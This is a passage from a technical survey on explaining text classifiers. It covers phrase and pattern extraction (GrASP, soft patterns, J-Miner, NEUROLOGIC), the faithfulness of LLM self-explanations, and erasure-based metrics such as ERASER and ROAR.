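$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - a - b + 2q, \qquad a + b - 1 \le q \le \min(a, b)$$

For the best Yelp list, fidelity must therefore be between 81.8% and 91.2%. For the improved factors on film reviews, the range is 63.5% to 88.9%, which is too wide to be of much use. Murdoch and Szlam write that their WikiMovies list approximates the LSTM with less than 6% error, but this figure is the difference between the list's accuracy and the LSTM's. The two could disagree on anywhere from 5.8% to 45.6% of the questions.

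High fidelity would not be enough either, because two accurate classifiers are usually both right and so agree on most texts. A list with 86.5% accuracy would agree with the LSTM on 83.1% of the Yelp reviews even if its mistakes were unrelated to the LSTM's. A more revealing test would use only the texts that the LSTM gets wrong. Agreeing with the LSTM on those texts means repeating its mistakes, which a list compiled from the true labels would be less likely to do.

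Accuracy is especially weak evidence on the film reviews because phrases found without a neural network can do equally well. In *SoPa*, Schwartz, Thomson and Smith (2018) used the same collection and a test set of the same size to evaluate a simple classifier trained on word patterns taken directly from the labelled sentences. It reached 75.5%, close to the lists from the LSTM. An older method that only counts words, which Murdoch and Szlam cite for comparison, reached 82.6%. The large gap between the factor lists and the gradient list on Yelp suggests that the factors pick out more useful phrases, but it doesn't show that the LSTM bases its decisions on them.

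### Patterns with gaps and word classes

A list of exact phrases treats "a riveting documentary" and "a gripping documentary" as unrelated. Shnarch, Levy and colleagues (2017), in *GrASP*, describe an algorithm whose patterns can contain gaps and classes of words. They developed it for argument mining, which includes finding sentences that make a claim about a given topic. One sentence might say that opponents "often argue that the open primary is unconstitutional", and another that a professor "suggested that affirmative action devalues" people's accomplishments. Apart from "that", they have hardly a word in common, but both match this pattern:

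[noun] [express] [that] [noun related to the topic] [sentiment word]

Here "express" covers any more specific verb, such as "argue", "suggest" or "state".

GrASP needs two sets of texts, such as sentences with and without claims. It labels every word with attributes, including its part of speech, broader terms from a dictionary and whether it expresses sentiment. It then ranks the attributes by information gain, which measures how much a match reduces uncertainty about the label:

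$$IG = H(Y) - P(m)\,H(Y \mid m) - P(\bar m)\,H(Y \mid \bar m)$$

$H$ is entropy, $Y$ is the label, and $m$ and $\bar m$ stand for a match and no match. Suppose 50 of 100 sentences are claims, and a pattern matches 20 sentences, 18 of them claims. Knowing whether the pattern matches lowers the entropy of the label from 1 bit to 0.87, so the gain is 0.13 bits.

GrASP keeps the 100 best attributes, leaving out any that largely duplicate a better one. It then builds patterns in rounds, either extending a pattern to the right, from [noun] to [noun] [express], or making it more specific, from [noun] to [noun related to the topic]. After each round, it keeps only the 100 best patterns. In the experiments, patterns had up to five attributes, and all matching words had to fall within a window of ten. Information gain also finds patterns whose presence suggests that a sentence is not a claim.

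Shnarch and colleagues used the patterns as inputs to logistic regression, which adds up one learned weight per matching pattern. They tested this model on Wikipedia articles about 58 topics, where only 2.5% of the sentences contained claims. Among the five sentences it ranked highest for each topic, 41.7% were claims, compared with 25.5% for a convolutional network. The comparison favoured GrASP, because the network had only the words, without the dictionary or grammar information. Single attributes reached 30.0%, so the longer patterns clearly helped. Precision dropped by 7.6 points when the parts of a pattern could match in any order, and by 10.3 points without the limit on distance.

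The resulting classifier replaces a neural network instead of explaining one, but the same algorithm can describe an existing model if the two sets of texts are chosen by how the model behaves on them. *GrASP* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Choshen and colleagues, 2021), the paper that released the algorithm as a software library, did this with an English–German translation model. From 13,000 sentences whose translations people had rated, it compared the best-translated quarter with the worst. The model did well on software instructions such as "select Control > Test Movie". It did poorly on some inputs with an adjective followed by two nouns, as in "new blog entry", where either the blog or the entry could be new.

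To explain a text classifier with GrASP, one would sort the texts by the classifier's label instead of the true one. GrASP would then find patterns that predict the classifier's decisions, and one could measure their fidelity. But such patterns show only a correlation. For example, the sign ">" predicts a good translation, but it may only indicate that the sentence comes from a software manual. Murdoch and Szlam's factors have an advantage here because they come from the LSTM's own calculations, so a word that merely appears alongside the words that drive the decision need not get a high factor.

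### When patterns overlap

Even a classifier that consists entirely of readable patterns can be hard to explain. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2022), in *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers*, combine GrASP patterns with logistic regression. In their three datasets, a text matched between 9 and 18 patterns on average, many of them special cases of one another. Their main example is the sentence "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant". It matches four patterns:

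| Pattern | Matching words | Weight towards "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| "nothing" followed by a positive word | nothing better | −0.9 |
| "nothing" | nothing | −0.4 |
| any positive word | better | +1.2 |
| "hot sausages" | hot sausages | +0.5 |

With a constant of −0.1, the total is +0.3, which gives a probability of 0.57 for "positive". "Better" comes first in a plain list of weights, but the other two patterns also match whenever a positive word follows "nothing". The three together contribute −0.1, so it is "hot sausages" that makes the classifier choose "positive".

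Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni treat the patterns as arguments that support or attack each other. One version of their method passes the weights of general patterns on to the more specific ones, which gives the weights above, −0.1 for "nothing better" and +0.5 for "hot sausages". The other version divides the weight of the specific pattern between the general ones, which gives "nothing" −0.85 and "better" +0.75, so "better" is again the strongest reason for the label. Both versions reproduce the classifier's output exactly. As with "good" in "the plot was not good", a word's importance depends on how the explanation divides a joint effect, even though every weight here is visible.

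### Soft patterns

GrASP's word classes come from dictionaries and grammar tools. The patterns of Schwartz and colleagues, called soft patterns, learn from the training data which words count as similar. Each pattern is a weighted finite-state automaton, a chain of states that a text passes through from start to end. At every state, there are three possible moves:

- **Match a word** and go to the next state.
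- **Absorb an extra word** and stay in the same state.
- **Skip ahead** to the next state without using a word.

A pattern for "what a great film" could therefore also match "what a great funny film", by absorbing "funny", or "what great film", by skipping "a". Each move has a score between 0 and 1. For a move that uses a word, the score is $\sigma(w \cdot v + b)$, where $v$ is the word's vector, $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. If $w$ is large, the state accepts only words with particular meanings. If $w$ is near zero and $b$ is high, it accepts almost any word. The score of a whole match is the product of its moves' scores, and the pattern's score for the text is that of its best match anywhere:

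$$s_p(x) = \max_{\text{matches}}\ \prod_{\text{moves}} (\text{score of the move})$$

A filter in a one-layer convolutional network is a soft pattern of fixed length. It allows only the first kind of move, uses no sigmoid, and adds the scores instead of multiplying them.

A network with 30 to 70 soft patterns reached 85.6% accuracy on the film reviews, compared with 84.8% for a bidirectional LSTM and 82.2% for a convolutional network. Allowing extra and skipped words contributed little. In a version that added the scores, accuracy on this task was 84.8% with them and 85.0% without, and on the two other tasks removing both lowered accuracy by at most half a point.

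Like GrASP with true labels, soft patterns replace a classifier, so their phrases explain the new network, not an LSTM that someone already uses. Even in the new network, a pattern has no exact wording, so Schwartz and colleagues describe it by the five highest-scoring training phrases. One pattern's list includes "mesmerizing portrait of a" and "clear-eyed portrait of an", and another's has "five minutes" and "first half-hour". As with convolutional filters, such a short list could miss a second group of phrases that scores a little lower.

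The pattern scores then go through a hidden layer, so Schwartz and colleagues find which patterns mattered in a text by setting each score to zero in turn and recording how the output changes. This can miss a deciding phrase if two patterns respond to it and either one alone is enough to produce the label.

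## Do word patterns still explain classifiers built on large language models?

A list of phrases can describe a classifier only if the same wordings keep turning up in the texts it sorts. Large language models make that condition harder to meet, because they can recognise a complaint in almost any wording. Developers usually turn one into a classifier by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on labelled examples until it answers a fixed prompt with a label. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) imitated such classifiers with two kinds of short rule. One kind checks which words occur in the text, and the other checks which words the network's hidden states point to, whether or not those words occur. On six two-class tasks, rules with sixteen hidden-state variables matched 88.8% of the classifiers' decisions on average, while rules with sixteen literal words matched 71.7%.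 The comparison put the literal-word rules at a greater disadvantage than those figures suggest.

### Reading words out of the hidden states

A language model scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying its last-layer vector by a matrix. Applying the same multiplication to a vector from an earlier layer gives a rough idea of which tokens that vector favours. Earlier layers encode information differently, though, so Gao and colleagues first convert the vector with a method called the Jacobian lens:

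$$r_{\ell,p} = U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell\, h_{\ell,p}), \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{p'\ge p}\frac{\partial h_{L,p'}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}\Bigr]$$

Here $h_{\ell,p}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and token position $p$, $L$ is the last layer, $U$ is the vocabulary matrix, and Norm is the model's final rescaling step. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the last layer, at the same position and all later ones. It is an average over 1,000 Wikipedia passages unrelated to the classification task.

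The rest of the procedure turns these scores into a rule:

1. At every token of the text, in each of the last ten of the network's 24 layers, keep the three highest-scoring vocabulary items. Throw out words from the prompt and words that name the task or its labels, such as "positive" or "toxic".
2. Count a word as active if it appears anywhere in these lists. Each word is now a yes/no variable for the whole text.
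3. Drop words that are active in fewer than 3% of the texts, and rank the others by how differently they behave in the two classes:
$$\Delta(v) = |\pi_1(v) - \pi_0(v)|$$
Here $\pi_1(v)$ is the share of texts labelled 1 by the classifier in which $v$ is active, and $\pi_0(v)$ is the same share for label 0.
4. Keep the top 16 and fit a score $z = b + \sum_j w_j c_j$, where $c_j$ is 1 if variable $j$ is active and 0 otherwise. The rule predicts label 1 if $z$ is above zero.

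Suppose "cash" is active in 80% of the messages that a classifier labels spam and in 10% of the others. The gap is 0.70, and a rule that uses only "cash" matches the classifier 85% of the time if both classes count equally. In general, the best rule that uses only the variable $v$ matches the classifier at a rate of $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\Delta(v)$, so the ranking puts the best single variables first. The ranking ignores overlap between variables, so two near the top may carry much the same information.

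Gao and colleagues fit the weights to the classifier's own labels, not the true ones, and then test the fixed rule on new texts. This measures fidelity, or how closely the rule matches the classifier's decisions. Murdoch and Szlam did not report fidelity for their phrase lists.

For the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the active variables included "bad", "worse" and "amazing". The network's states pointed to "amazing" at "soooo", presumably because people stretch "so" when they gush. "Amazing" counted towards "positive", but "bad" and "worse" outweighed it, so the rule labelled the tweet negative, as the classifier did.

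### Sixteen variables against sixteen words

The main experiments used Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned separately for each task. The literal-word rules had the same ranking, the same number of variables and the same fitting procedure. The table shows how often each rule gave the classifier's label:

| Fidelity (%) | Always the commonest label | 16 literal words | 16 internal variables |
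|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 50.0 | 92.3 | 98.3 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 56.2 | 62.3 | 84.3 |
| Formal or informal style | 51.5 | 78.7 | 95.3 |
| Film reviews | 52.2 | 69.8 | 89.5 |
| Toxic comments | 57.2 | 61.0 | 90.5 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 54.8 | 66.3 | 75.0 |
| HateXplain (hate speech, more than two classes) | 47.7 | 65.3 | 66.0 |

A single internal variable matched 76.7% of the decisions on the six two-class tasks. Logical rules that combine at most five variables with AND, OR and NOT matched 86.0% on average.

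The results behind these averages vary widely by task. Both kinds of rule do well on spam, since spammers use a small stock of words. On toxic comments, rules based on literal words do barely better than always guessing the most common label. Neither kind does well on sarcasm, where even 64 internal variables matched only 82.8% of the classifier's decisions. On HateXplain, the internal variables have almost no advantage over literal words. The HateXplain classifier was right on only 62.2% of the test posts, so its decisions may not follow any short rule.

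Agreement on texts that the classifier gets wrong is a harder test. The six classifiers made 281 errors on the test texts. The internal rules reproduced 66.2% of these errors, well above the 50.9% for the literal rules. The internal rules still missed about a third, and errors are often the decisions that people most want explained.

The advantage of internal variables also held for five other models, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Phi families, on four of the tasks. The largest had about four billion parameters, which is small for a language model in 2026.

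Gao and colleagues then found that an active variable's name occurred in the text in only 9.8% of cases. When they refitted the rules using only activations without such a match, fidelity hardly changed, at 88.6%. It fell to 63.3% when they used only the literal matches. They conclude that most of the information in the rules comes from internal activity "beyond literal surface matching".

### An uneven comparison

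These experiments do not show that the classifiers no longer depend on particular wordings, mainly because the literal baseline was so weak.

It uses only single words, so it cannot contain "not good" or any other phrase. The 3% floor also excludes every word that occurs in fewer than 72 of the 2,400 texts from which most of the rules were built, and few insults are that common. For sarcasm, only 24 words passed the floor, so the rule's 16 words had to come from a list of mostly ordinary words. The pools of internal variables contained 521 to 6,550 candidates per task.

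An internal variable also covers much more than one word. In one toxic comment, the "hate" variable became active at both "dark" and "shameless". The variable behaves like a large class of words and phrases, and deciding what belongs to the class takes most of a neural network. A list of sixteen variables is therefore larger than a list of sixteen words, even though the two look equally short.

The 9.8% figure has a similar problem because it counts a match only when the variable's name appears letter for letter, so "worse" does not match "worst". When "hate" is active at "shameless", the check counts no match, even though a reader can point to "shameless" as the evidence. The classifier receives only the words of the prompt and the text, so a low match rate cannot mean that the evidence lies elsewhere.

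Gao and colleagues also trained a separate text encoder with 33 million parameters to predict the 16 variables from the text alone, and fed its predictions into the unchanged rules. Fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%, even though the encoder got all 16 variables right on only 18.4% of the texts. Its mistakes tended to help, because when they changed the rule's score, they moved it towards the classifier's label 86.1% of the time.

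These variables may not be grounds for the decision at all. Names like "bad" and "happy" are near-synonyms of the label words that the procedure throws out. The prompt describes the task before it presents the text, so the network can start classifying the text while processing it. A variable named "bad" may be a sign of that classification rather than a reason for it, and a rule built on such signs would have high fidelity without explaining much.

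Gao and colleagues have a partial answer. At layer 14, the label could not yet be read at the end of the prompt, where the classifier gives its answer. Labels read there matched the final decision only 55 to 60% of the time on tweets, film reviews and toxic comments, while rules based on the text's own tokens at that layer already matched it 83 to 89% of the time. This shows that the judgement had not reached the end of the prompt, but it could still have formed at the tokens of the text. Leaving out the text's last token, where such a judgement would be most complete, lowered fidelity from 84.3% to 82.3% on tweets and from 90.5% to 85.5% on toxic comments. Settling the matter would require changing the hidden states directly and checking whether the label changes accordingly, which they did not do.

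High fidelity also doesn't show that the names are good descriptions. On four of the tasks, Gao and colleagues replaced the Jacobian lens with a direct readout of the earlier layers, and fidelity rose from 89.9% to 90.8%. Only 24 of the 64 variables in the resulting rules had complete English words as names. The other names were word fragments like "erci" and tokens from other scripts. Features from a sparse autoencoder, which have no names, reached 91.7%.

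A fair baseline would give phrases the same chances:

- The candidates should include phrases of several words, patterns with gaps, and classes of similar words, as GrASP's patterns do.
- The 3% floor should apply to a whole class of words, because almost no individual phrase would pass it. "Not good" would have to occur in 72 of 2,400 tweets.
- The comparison should run over a range of lengths, until the phrase list either catches up or stops improving. Doubling the literal rules to 32 single words gave 74.6% on five of the tasks, compared with 91.6% for 16 internal variables, so length alone is not the answer.

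The most direct version would start from the internal variables and treat the words at which each one became active in the original texts as a word class. It would then apply the 16 classes to new texts without running the network. If fidelity stays near 88.8%, the classifier depends on wordings, but on far more of them than a short list can hold. If fidelity drops sharply, the same words must have different effects in different contexts. The gap would probably shrink most on toxic comments, where many rare insults have the same effect.

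### Deleting the words behind a variable

Gao and colleagues did run one test that links the variables to the text. For each text, they picked the active variable with the largest effect on the rule's score and deleted the words at which it had become active. The rule predicts which way the classifier's score should then move. For comparison, they deleted the same number of words at random:

| Score moved as predicted (%) | Texts tested | Words behind the variable | Random words |
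|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 164 of 300 | 73.8 | 59.2 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 401 of 600 | 55.6 | 46.8 |
| Formality | 263 of 600 | 57.0 | 46.4 |
| Film reviews | 482 of 600 | 51.5 | 39.0 |
| Toxic comments | 219 of 600 | 59.4 | 37.9 |
| Sarcasm | 545 of 600 | 68.4 | 61.7 |

The chosen words beat the random ones on every task, by 12.5 points on average. In the comment with "dark" and "shameless", deleting both words moved the classifier's score from +7.00 to −6.13 and changed the label from toxic to non-toxic, while deleting "won" and "best" did not change the label.

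In absolute terms, the predictions were only modestly accurate, at 61% on average and barely above 50% for film reviews. An unchanged score counted as a failure, which may be why some of the random rates are so low. The test also records only the direction of the change, so a tiny movement counts as much as a reversal. Over a third of the texts were excluded, for instance because no variable was active or because the deletion would have removed at least half the text. The words behind a variable do matter to the classifier, but the strongest variable in the rule often predicts poorly how the score will change when its words are deleted.

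### From neurons to keywords

In *NEUROLOGIC*, Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) tried to translate internal variables back into words. They used a DistilBERT model that sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. For each class, they looked for neurons (single entries in the network's vectors) whose values are high for that class and low for the others. They gave each neuron a threshold to turn its value into a yes/no variable, and a decision tree combined these variables into logical rules.

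They tied each rule to the text by masking keywords in particular positions, such as "sad" at the end of a tweet, and checking whether the rule stopped applying. In the first two layers, the main rule for sadness depended mostly on common words like "the" and "of". By the last layer, it depended on "sad", "lost", "depression" and "nightmare". These keywords appeared at the start, at the end and after verbs, so position seems to add little by that layer.

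The rules from the last layer reached an accuracy of 80.58%, against 80.59% for the network. As with Murdoch and Szlam's phrase lists, similar accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity, and the rules and the network could still disagree on up to 39% of the tweets. The keywords alone did much worse. They detected sadness with an F1 of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for a general dictionary of emotional words. That dictionary was a weak baseline because it was not made for tweets or for this network.

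### Gaps, absences and counts

Some of what a transformer responds to would not fit in a phrase list of any length. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for rules in the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. An attention head computes its output at position $t$ as a weighted average over the tokens so far:

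$$y_t = \sum_{i\le t} a_{t,i}\,W_V x_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{e^{(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_i)}}{\sum_{j\le t} e^{(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_j)}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of token $i$, and $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices. The weights $a_{t,i}$ add up to 1, so a larger weight on one token leaves less for the others. Friedman and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break the outputs into features, and asked which combinations of tokens switch a feature on. They describe three kinds of rule.

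A skip-gram rule matches two tokens in order, with anything in between. For example, one first-layer feature activates at "then" if "If" came earlier, as in "If you want to take the risk, then". GrASP's patterns can express this rule, but an unbroken phrase can't.

An absence rule applies only when a particular token is missing. For example, another feature marks the end of web addresses, where "://" comes before "com". If "twitter" also appears, it gets more attention than "://" and slightly lowers the feature's value, so the feature stays off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "://" has an attention score of 2 and adds 1 to the feature, while "twitter" has a score of 3 and adds −0.1. If no other tokens compete, the feature's value is 1 without "twitter". With it, "://" keeps only 27% of the attention, and the value drops to 0.20. A second "twitter" lowers it to 0.07.

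Friedman and colleagues saw the same decline in real texts when they inserted one to four copies of a distracting token. Most of the features they studied had potential distractors, which were already common in the first layer. Distractors are less frequent in ordinary text, where 5 to 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram also contained its distractor.

A counting rule depends on how often a token occurs. For example, one feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. Friedman and colleagues found only a few such cases.

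Highlighting words can miss these rules. If a feature stays on because "twitter" is missing, there is nothing to highlight, and masking the words that are present won't reveal the condition. SPEX misses such conditions too, because it looks for interactions among the words of one text. Finding them would require inserting words as well as masking them. With a counting rule, removing one "games" out of five may change very little, so each copy looks unimportant even though together they decide the outcome.

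About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, but later layers needed more rules, and the rules fit them less well. The test was also lenient because the rules had to separate a feature's strongest examples from random texts in which the feature was inactive, and few of those texts were near misses. GPT-2 small is a general language model, so the study shows what attention can compute but doesn't show that any classifier's labels depend on absences or counts.

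### Can a model name its own deciding words?

With a large language model, a much easier method is to prompt the model to name the words that determined its label. The answer usually reads well, but the model generates it in the same way as any other text, so it need not reflect the computation behind the label.

Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, asked ChatGPT to label 100 sentences from film reviews and to give every word a score between −1 and 1, either before or after choosing the label. They compared these scores with erasure and LIME by removing the highest-scoring words and recording how ChatGPT's stated confidence changed. When the label came first, removal lowered confidence by an average of 0.27 for both ChatGPT's own scores and LIME, and by 0.20 for erasure. No method was best on all five of their measures, but the methods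 disagreed strongly about which words mattered.

That is weaker support for ChatGPT's explanations than it sounds. Removing one word rarely changed the stated confidence, so the tests were poor at separating good explanations from bad ones. The scores were also coarse, with only three to six different values in a typical 18-word sentence, mostly round numbers such as 0.5. In a review that begins "It's never a good sign", ChatGPT gave "good" a score of +0.8. This reflects the word's usual meaning rather than its effect next to "never", although the prompt did ask for a scale from negative to positive sentiment. Asking for the scores also changed the classifier, lowering its accuracy from 92% to between 85 and 88%.

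Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, used a check that needs no confidence scores. They asked a model to list the words without which no one could determine the label. They then replaced those words with a redaction marker and asked for the label again in a new session, with "unknown" as one of the options. If the model could still classify the text, the list failed the check. Without a new session, the model might change its answer just to fit the conversation.

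The results depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. With the largest Llama 2 model, lists of important words passed the check on two of four tasks, but not on film reviews. For sentiment, such lists worked best with Mistral, while Falcon did better when it redacted the text itself. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people should not trust these explanations in general. Their check is strict, though, because a long review may contain ten reasons for its label, and a list of five real ones would fail.

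Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, measured how much of the problem is the model's choice of words. They asked two Tulu-2 models, which are versions of Llama 2, for the single most important word, masked it and checked whether the label changed. They also trained the models to name the word with the highest erasure score. The table shows how often the label changed:

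| Label changed (%) | Tweets (sentiment) | SNLI | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, before training | 12.0 | 19.9 | 24.8 |
| 7 billion parameters, after training | 30.0 | 45.7 | 19.9 |
| 13 billion parameters, before training | 14.0 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| 13 billion parameters, after training | 25.5 | 29.9 | 28.1 |

The rates before training are low partly because often no single word could have changed the label. On a sample of 1,000 tweets, masking the word with the highest erasure score changed the smaller model's label 34.2% of the time. With two classes, this is about the highest rate possible for a single word, because if any word can reverse the label, so can the word that lowers its probability most. The words the model itself chose changed the label 12.4% of the time, so it identified a deciding word for roughly a third of the tweets that had one. For the larger model,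 the rate was 13.4% out of a possible 30.4%.

Training closed much of this gap on tweets, and the benefit carried over when the models could list several words. Training on the correct labels instead did not help, so the improvement came from each model learning about its own behaviour. Doi and colleagues report that accuracy on the tasks hardly changed. Both models are far weaker than those of 2026.

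A model can also learn to explain a fixed copy of itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, removed parts of a prompt, such as a hint about the right answer, and recorded whether the original model's answer changed. They then trained a copy to predict from the full prompt whether the answer would change. Copies of the original generally made better predictions than other models with the same training, even when the other models were more capable. This suggests that a model has some access to its own workings that an outside observer lacks, though it needed special training to use that access.

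The other recent evidence is mixed. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared the concepts that most affected a model's answers with those its explanations mentioned, and found explanations that were plausible but unfaithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations helped an observer predict its behaviour. They contained information the observer could not have worked out from the model's inputs and outputs alone, but some were highly misleading.

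Part of the disagreement may come from the tests. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and that small changes in wording can alter its decision. So a label that changes after masking may have changed for another reason. Repeating each test several times, with and without the masking, would show how much of the effect is noise. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) inserts a word instead of masking one, checks whether the label changes, and then looks for the word in the new explanation. Insertion is also needed to expose a rule that depends on a word's absence.

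In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) remove from the input every concept that the model's explanation did not credit, then ask the question again. This made explanations more faithful on two datasets and with several model families, without retraining. The new answer can't draw on the removed material, much as the predictor in a two-network rationale model sees only the words the extractor kept. The method also has the same loophole as the rationale model, because the LLM saw the full text when it chose which concepts to credit.

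## How can we test whether the classifier relied on the phrase?

Most tests of faithfulness remove the highlighted words from a text, or remove all the others, and run the classifier again. DeYoung and colleagues defined a score for each kind of removal and published both with ERASER, their collection of datasets for testing explanations. If $f(x)$ is the probability of the predicted label for the text $x$, and $r$ is the rationale, then

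$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

Here $x \setminus r$ is the text without the rationale, and $f(r)$ is the probability when the classifier receives only the rationale. If the classifier relied on the rationale, removing it should lower confidence a lot, so high comprehensiveness is good. Keeping only the rationale should lower confidence little, so low sufficiency is good. Some researchers, including Chrysostomou and Aletras, reverse the sufficiency scale so that higher is better, but the figures below use ERASER's scale.

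The invented review "the plot was not good" gives these scores:

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| "good" | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| "not good" | 0.38 | 0.00 |

"Not good" is fully sufficient, and no other word in the sentence has any effect, yet its comprehensiveness is less than half that of "not". Removing both words lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.38, to 0.50. Removing only "not" lowers it by 0.80, to 0.08. The extra 0.42 comes from "good", which remains in the sentence and is evidence against "negative". Selecting rationales by comprehensiveness therefore tends to pick the negation and leave out the word it negates.

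*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, by Zhao and Aletras, normalises comprehensiveness by dividing it by the drop caused by replacing the full text with a blank one. "Not good" then scores exactly 1 and "not" scores 2.1. A value above 1 means the remaining words favour a different label.

For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues keep the top-ranked tokens, up to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. They also compute both measures using the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and average the results.

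### Agreement with human readers

ERASER brings together seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. In the table, Cohen's κ measures how well the annotators agreed, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement:

| Dataset | Task | Examples | Average tokens | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not affect an outcome? | 9,889 | 4,761 | not measured |
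| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 10,671 | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative? | 2,000 | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Do the sources support or refute a claim? | 110,190 | 327 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question about a passage true? | 32,091 | 303 | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Multiple-choice questions about common sense | 10,917 | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 944,816 | 16 | 0.74 |

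To compare a phrase with one of these markings, DeYoung and colleagues divide the number of words the two share by the number that occur in either, and count a match if the result is above 0.5. If an annotator marked "not good", then "was not good" matches because it shares two words out of three, while "not" shares only one out of two and does not match. They compute one F1 score from these matches and another from individual tokens. For methods that give every token a score, they use the area under the precision–recall curve.

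None of these measures runs the classifier, so they test only plausibility. The difference between plausibility and faithfulness shows up in real results. DeYoung and colleagues compared three scoring methods on film reviews, using a network that combines BERT with an LSTM. Attention here means the weights with which the network mixes its token vectors into one:

| Method | Overlap with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
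|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

The words attention highlighted matched the annotators' choices best, but removing the words LIME highlighted lowered the classifier's confidence most. LIME's words matched the annotators' choices hardly better than chance.

The random row is just as informative, because removing random words also lowers confidence. On e-SNLI, attention had a sufficiency score of 0.583, which is worse than the 0.487 for random words.

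### Texts unlike any in the training data

Both scores depend on how the classifier handles texts with missing words, but classifiers normally learn from complete texts. Confidence may drop because the classifier relied on the missing words, or only because the altered text is unlike the texts it learned from. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) makes this objection and argues that tests should use altered texts that resemble the training data. Most earlier evaluations had deleted words or replaced them with a fixed value.

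Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, give direct evidence of the problem. They trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on classification tasks in the usual way and then masked every token. The classifier did worse than always guessing the most common label, a baseline it should at least match with no words to go on. Such models learn to handle masks before they learn to classify, but typically with only 12 to 15% of the tokens masked. Later training on complete texts may also undo what they learned about the mask token.

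Researchers have tried three remedies: weakening words instead of removing them, retraining the classifier after each removal, and training it to accept masks from the start.

### Weakening words instead of removing them

Zhao and Aletras blank out part of each word's vector, in proportion to the word's salience score:

$$x'_i = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is a list of zeros and ones, and $q_i$ is the probability that an entry is 1, which keeps the matching entry of the word's vector. For sufficiency, $q_i$ is the word's score $a_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and for comprehensiveness it is $1-a_i$. A word with a score of 0.9 thus keeps about 90% of its vector in the sufficiency test and loses about 90% in the comprehensiveness test. This removes the need for a cut-off and distinguishes two methods that pick the same top words but weight them differently,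 which the ordinary scores cannot do.

Zhao and Aletras compared the soft and ordinary scores using pairs of explanations for the same text, one from a real method and one made of random numbers. They counted how often the real explanation scored better. With comprehensiveness, it did so in 52.9% of pairs using the soft score and 39.4% using the ordinary one. With sufficiency, the rates were 46.2% for the soft score and 34.9% for the ordinary one.

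The improvement is consistent, but the rates are poor, since random guessing would give 50%. Ties may explain part of the shortfall, because they count as failures. The formulas treat any rise in confidence as no change, so two explanations can get the same score. But a measure that picks the real explanation barely half the time is still of little use for judging any single text. The comparison also assumes that the real methods are more faithful than random numbers, which is what such measures are meant to test.

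A partly blanked vector may also be unlike the inputs the classifier was trained on. Many networks are trained with dropout, which blanks a small share of entries at random, but blanking 90% of a word's vector goes far beyond that. The soft scores are nevertheless also used with large language models. *Noiser* (2025), a method for scoring the words in a model's input, uses the sum of these scores as its measure of faithfulness.

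### Retraining after every removal

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is a test first devised for images. Applied to text, it removes the words being tested and retrains the classifier on what remains, so that texts with missing words are no longer unlike its training data. If the removed words mattered, the retrained classifier should do worse than one retrained with the same number of random words removed.

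Redundant evidence can hide the effect. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a faithful method may highlight only "great", because the classifier did not need the rest. After the removal, the retrained classifier can use "liked" and do just as well. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore recompute the scores at every step:

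1. Train a classifier and score the words of every text.
2. Mask the top-scoring 10% of the tokens and train a new classifier on the masked texts.
3. Score the remaining words with the new classifier, mask another 10%, and retrain.
4. Continue until every token is masked, and compare the resulting curve with the curve for random masking.

They summarise the two curves in one number:

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\text{area between the random curve and the method's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and the fully masked result}}$$

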